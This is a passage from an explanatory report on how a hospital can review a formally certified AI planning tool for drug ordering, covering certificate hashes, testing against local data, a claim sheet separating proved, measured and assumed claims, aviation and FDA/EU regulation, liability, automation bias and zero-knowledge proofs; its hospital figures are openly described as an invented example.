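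An accepted certificate may still concern a different system from the one in use. Ammann points out that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it applies to the system in front of them. One remedy is a *hash*, a short code that a program computes from a file and that changes if anybody alters the file. The tool can attach hashes of the model, the input data and the recommendation to each certificate, and the reviewer can recompute them from the hospital's own copies. It also helps to pick ten past recommendations at random and rebuild their inputs from the records for the day each was made. Warning signs include a certificate older than the latest change to the model, a single certificate covering every drug, and an action on the screen that differs from the one in the certified policy.

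### Testing the model on new data

Testing the tool by counting how often the drug runs out takes too long. To support the 7% limit with 95% confidence, the hospital would need to get through 42 shortages in a row, each starting with full stock, without the drug running out. Even if the true risk were 3.2%, the chance of this would be only about one in four.

Testing the model's individual numbers is faster, because each shortage provides several observations. Suppose the hospital has records of 80 steps that started with full stock, none of which the vendor used to build the model. If stock ran low after 33 of them, that would be consistent with the model's limit of 44.3%, but 46 would be strong evidence against the model, because a count that high would have a probability of only about 1% even if the true rate were at the limit.

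The records should come from this hospital and from a later period than the vendor's data. The reviewer should also ask whether the records cover a nationwide shortage. Poor evidence includes a good fit to the data the vendor used to build the model, and a successful simulation that uses the same probabilities as the model.

### Who approved the specification, and who receives the alarm

Someone with the authority to accept the risk should have approved the specification, written in words they understood. At a hospital, this might be the committee that oversees medicines. Good evidence of approval is a dated decision with examples of outcomes the committee wanted the specification to accept or reject. "Our engineers chose 10%" is a bad answer, because how much risk patients should bear is not an engineering question. Ammann also asks whether the people affected by such choices, who here include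 patients, see them as legitimate.

Brown and colleagues describe two checks that apply here. The first is whether the formal specification is a *conservative* version of the informal one, meaning that anything that satisfies the formal specification also satisfies what people meant. A specification that the tool can satisfy by sending every patient elsewhere fails this check. The second is whether there are requirements that nobody wrote down, since a proof covers only the stated ones.

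Finally, the reviewer asks what observation would contradict each assumption, who would be told, and what staff would do next. A vendor with a good answer can name the alarm level, the expected delay before a real change sets it off, and a fallback that does not depend on the assumption that failed. Saying that performance is monitored continuously is a bad answer if nobody can say what would make them withdraw the guarantee. The hospital can test the monitoring by feeding in a false record and seeing whether anyone responds.

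### A claim sheet for the pharmacy tool

The results fit on one page. The hospital's figures here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Claim | Status | Evidence | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the model's limits hold and staff always follow the advice, the risk is at most 7% from full stock and 15.7% from low stock | Proved | Certificate, rechecked by the hospital | Vendor |
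| The checker accepts only valid certificates | Proved, except for the code that reads its files | Machine-checked proof | Checker's developers |
| Full stock runs low with probability at most 44.3% | Measured | 400 of 1,000 steps at forty hospitals, 33 of 80 here | Vendor |
| Express orders fail with probability at most 9.3% | Measured | 50 of 1,000 orders at forty hospitals | Vendor |
| The stock record is right | Measured | All 60 stocktakes this year agreed | Pharmacy |
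| Staff place every recommended order | Measured, and false | 96 of the last 100 | Pharmacy |
| Full stock cannot disappear in one step | Assumed | None, and a recall would break it | Vendor |
| Other users of the tool do not overload the suppliers | Assumed | None | Vendor |
| Next year will resemble the years in the data | Assumed | Monitor in place | Vendor and pharmacy |
| These risks are acceptable for this drug | Assumed | Medicines committee's decision | Hospital |

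The sixth line means that the headline guarantee does not apply to this hospital. The 15.7% limit follows from the model's ranges only if staff place at least 99% of the recommended orders. At 96%, the worst case from low stock is 16.2%. Because the 96% comes from a sample of only 100, the true rate could be as low as about 90%, which would raise the worst case to 17%. The reviewer can ask the vendor for a new certificate with limits of 8% and 17.5%, which hold for any rate from 90% to 100% if the model is right about what happens when staff wait.

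The seventh and eighth lines are more serious because nobody has evidence for them. The hospital could ask the vendor to add recalls to the model and to disclose how many customers rely on the same suppliers. If the vendor refuses, the hospital can still use the tool, but it should assume the 7% applies only in ordinary times.

### What regulators ask for

Brown and colleagues explain that aviation's formal-methods supplement accepts a method only if it is *sound*, meaning that it never declares a property true when it might be false. Developers must also use notation with an exact mathematical meaning. Under the draft, proofs could replace some tests, but developers still had to test the finished program.

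A separate document, DO-330, covers the software tools that developers use to produce their evidence and sorts them into five levels, of which level 1 is the strictest. *Tools Evidence Arguments and Standards* reproduces a table by Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins in which the required level depends on what a tool could get wrong. For the most critical flight software, a development tool must reach level 1, and a tool that could only fail to detect an error needs level 5. A verification tool needs level 4 if engineers use its results to justify skipping other work.

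If a small checker confirms every result, there is less reason to put the large program that finds the proofs through an expensive approval. In *Formal Methods Tool Qualification*, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues (2017) investigated whether developers could qualify the checker instead of a model checker, a program that searches all the possible behaviours of a system. The NASA-funded study also simulated the qualification of the model checker Kind 2, according to NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330*. The savings depend on the checker being simple and on somebody also examining the programs that run before and after it.

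Neither document focuses on whether the requirements match real conditions. According to a report published by the FAA on the reasoning behind DO-178C, the main guidance for airborne software, DO-178C relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. For a collision warning system, other engineers therefore have to check whether pilots really respond within five seconds.

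American medical regulation has almost the opposite emphasis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) which software escapes regulation as a medical device. The current version dates from 29 January. It replaced one from 6 January, which had itself replaced the 2022 guidance, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports. To escape, software must meet four criteria:

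- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition, and does not replace their judgement.
- The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

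The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by explaining the method in plain language and describing the data, so that doctors can judge whether it represents their patients. Developers should also report the results of clinical studies, including groups for which performance is untested or varies a lot, and the software should point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. These recommendations concern how well the model fits reality, and they don't include a proof. A certificate might still help if a professional can follow it, which is possible with the four names that certified the delivery plan but not with a million-line log.

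The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the last criterion, because there is too little time to review the basis for a recommendation. A tool that orders stock is probably outside this guidance, since it gives no advice about a patient's treatment. If it recommended which patients should get the last vials, the guidance would probably apply, and in an emergency the tool would probably count as a device.

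The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers and users of high-risk AI systems. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* advises companies to use the extra time before these duties apply to prepare their governance, documentation, testing and monitoring. Testing and monitoring can reveal whether a model matches real conditions. A provider could include a certificate in the documentation, but the Act does not require one for approval.

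*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards meant to help companies comply were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption gives vendors a reason to avoid significant design changes to planning tools they sell before these dates.

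The Act may cover a planning tool even if it learns nothing from data, since the amended version has a code for bodies that assess systems "based on search and optimisation". But the amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which is one of the ways a system can be classed as high-risk. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Optimising performance or efficiency alone does not count. According to Orrick, a component whose failure would endanger people still qualifies. A tool that schedules power stations to keep the grid stable could therefore be high-risk, while a pharmacy's ordering tool probably is not.

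| Rules | Do they examine the proof? | Do they examine the model's fit to reality? |
|---|---|---|
| DO-333 | Yes | Only through the assumptions, which need justification |
| DO-330 | Yes, by examining the tools behind it | No |
| FDA guidance | No | Yes, through data and clinical studies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Not specifically | Partly, through testing and monitoring |

None of these regimes requires both a check of the proof and a direct test of the model against the world. The pharmacy's ordering tool probably falls under none of them, so unless the hospital reviews the tool itself, there may be no independent review.

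### Responsibility when a recommendation does harm

Some harm will occur even if everyone does their job. With a 7% limit, a hospital that enters 50 shortages a year with full stock could run out of a drug three or four times without any line on the claim sheet being false. A single failure therefore does not show whether anyone was at fault. Investigators have to check which lines on the sheet held.

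Legal liability depends on the country's law and the contract, even when the certificate is valid. The hospital should read the contract alongside the claim sheet. If the vendor accepts responsibility only for the claims listed as proved, the hospital bears nearly all the risk that matters.

It seems fairest to make whoever can best check a line responsible for it. Only the vendor knows how many hospitals use the tool, so the vendor should be responsible if suppliers are overloaded. The pharmacy is responsible for its stock record. Agreeing on this in advance can prevent a dispute like the one that followed the blackout in Spain.

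The FDA's guidance expects professionals to rely on their own judgement when they make the final decision. This is reasonable for things they can see, such as a patient's allergies. But a pharmacist cannot judge whether the 9.3% limit is right, and making them responsible for it would protect the vendor without protecting patients.

The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestions. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or to overlook something because the computer did not mention it. Certificates may strengthen this tendency, because a pharmacist who overrides a certified recommendation will have to explain themselves if the drug runs out, while one who follows bad advice can point to the proof. A hospital can reduce this pressure by accepting any override that comes with a stated reason. The certificate then has to allow for overrides,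 which is another argument for the version that still holds if staff follow only 90% of the advice.

### When the model or the data is confidential

A vendor may refuse to share the model because it contains suppliers' prices, or the records because they belong to other hospitals. The FDA recommends that developers explain the basis of their software's recommendations whether or not the software is proprietary, and a hospital can insist that vendors do the same. The simplest compromise is to have an independent auditor see everything under a confidentiality agreement and complete the claim sheet.

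Another option is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets someone check that a statement is true without learning anything else. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to proofs that a set of yes-or-no conditions has no solution. "No permitted plan makes five deliveries" is a claim of this kind.

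The vendor first commits to every line of the proof, which hides the lines from the reviewer and prevents the vendor from changing them later. Each line becomes a polynomial whose roots stand for its parts. If 3 stands for "driver A takes delivery 1" and 5 for "driver B takes delivery 1", the line "driver A or driver B takes delivery 1" becomes (*x* − 3)(*x* − 5). The reviewer can then check whether a line follows from two earlier ones by checking equations between the polynomials, without seeing the lines themselves.

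This takes a lot of memory. With a 32-gigabyte limit, an earlier system, ZKUNSAT, ran out of memory on 290 of 510 proofs from a 2002 competition. Checking several steps together as a chain saves memory, but the lengths of the chains reveal something about the proof. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore pad or split the chains to the same length. With a length of 16, their system certified about 62% more problems than ZKUNSAT and needed less than a quarter of the memory to certify the same number. Problems from 2002 are modest by current standards, so large planning problems are probably still out of reach.

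In their work the conditions are public and only the proof is secret. This lets a vendor protect a search method, and the reviewer loses nothing because the model is still open to inspection. *Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) describes ZKUNSAT as also working when the conditions are private. But then the reviewer learns only that some hidden set of conditions has no solution. Those conditions could be based on last month's clearance table, or on a model in which express orders never fail.

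Committing to the model as well would solve part of this problem. An auditor could inspect the model once and confirm which sealed version is the right one, and every later certificate would have to refer to that version. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques that could let organisations share certificates without exposing private information, but says they need further work to fit problems of this kind.

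Confidential data are harder to handle than confidential proofs. Cryptography can show that a vendor correctly counted 50 failures in 1,000 sealed order records, but not that the records are true or that the vendor left none out. The hospital can still test a secret model. Before each step, the pharmacy records the tool's estimated probability that stock will run low, and later compares it with what happened. After 80 steps, the hospital has the same kind of evidence as a reviewer who has seen the model, although it still cannot tell which mechanisms the model leaves out.
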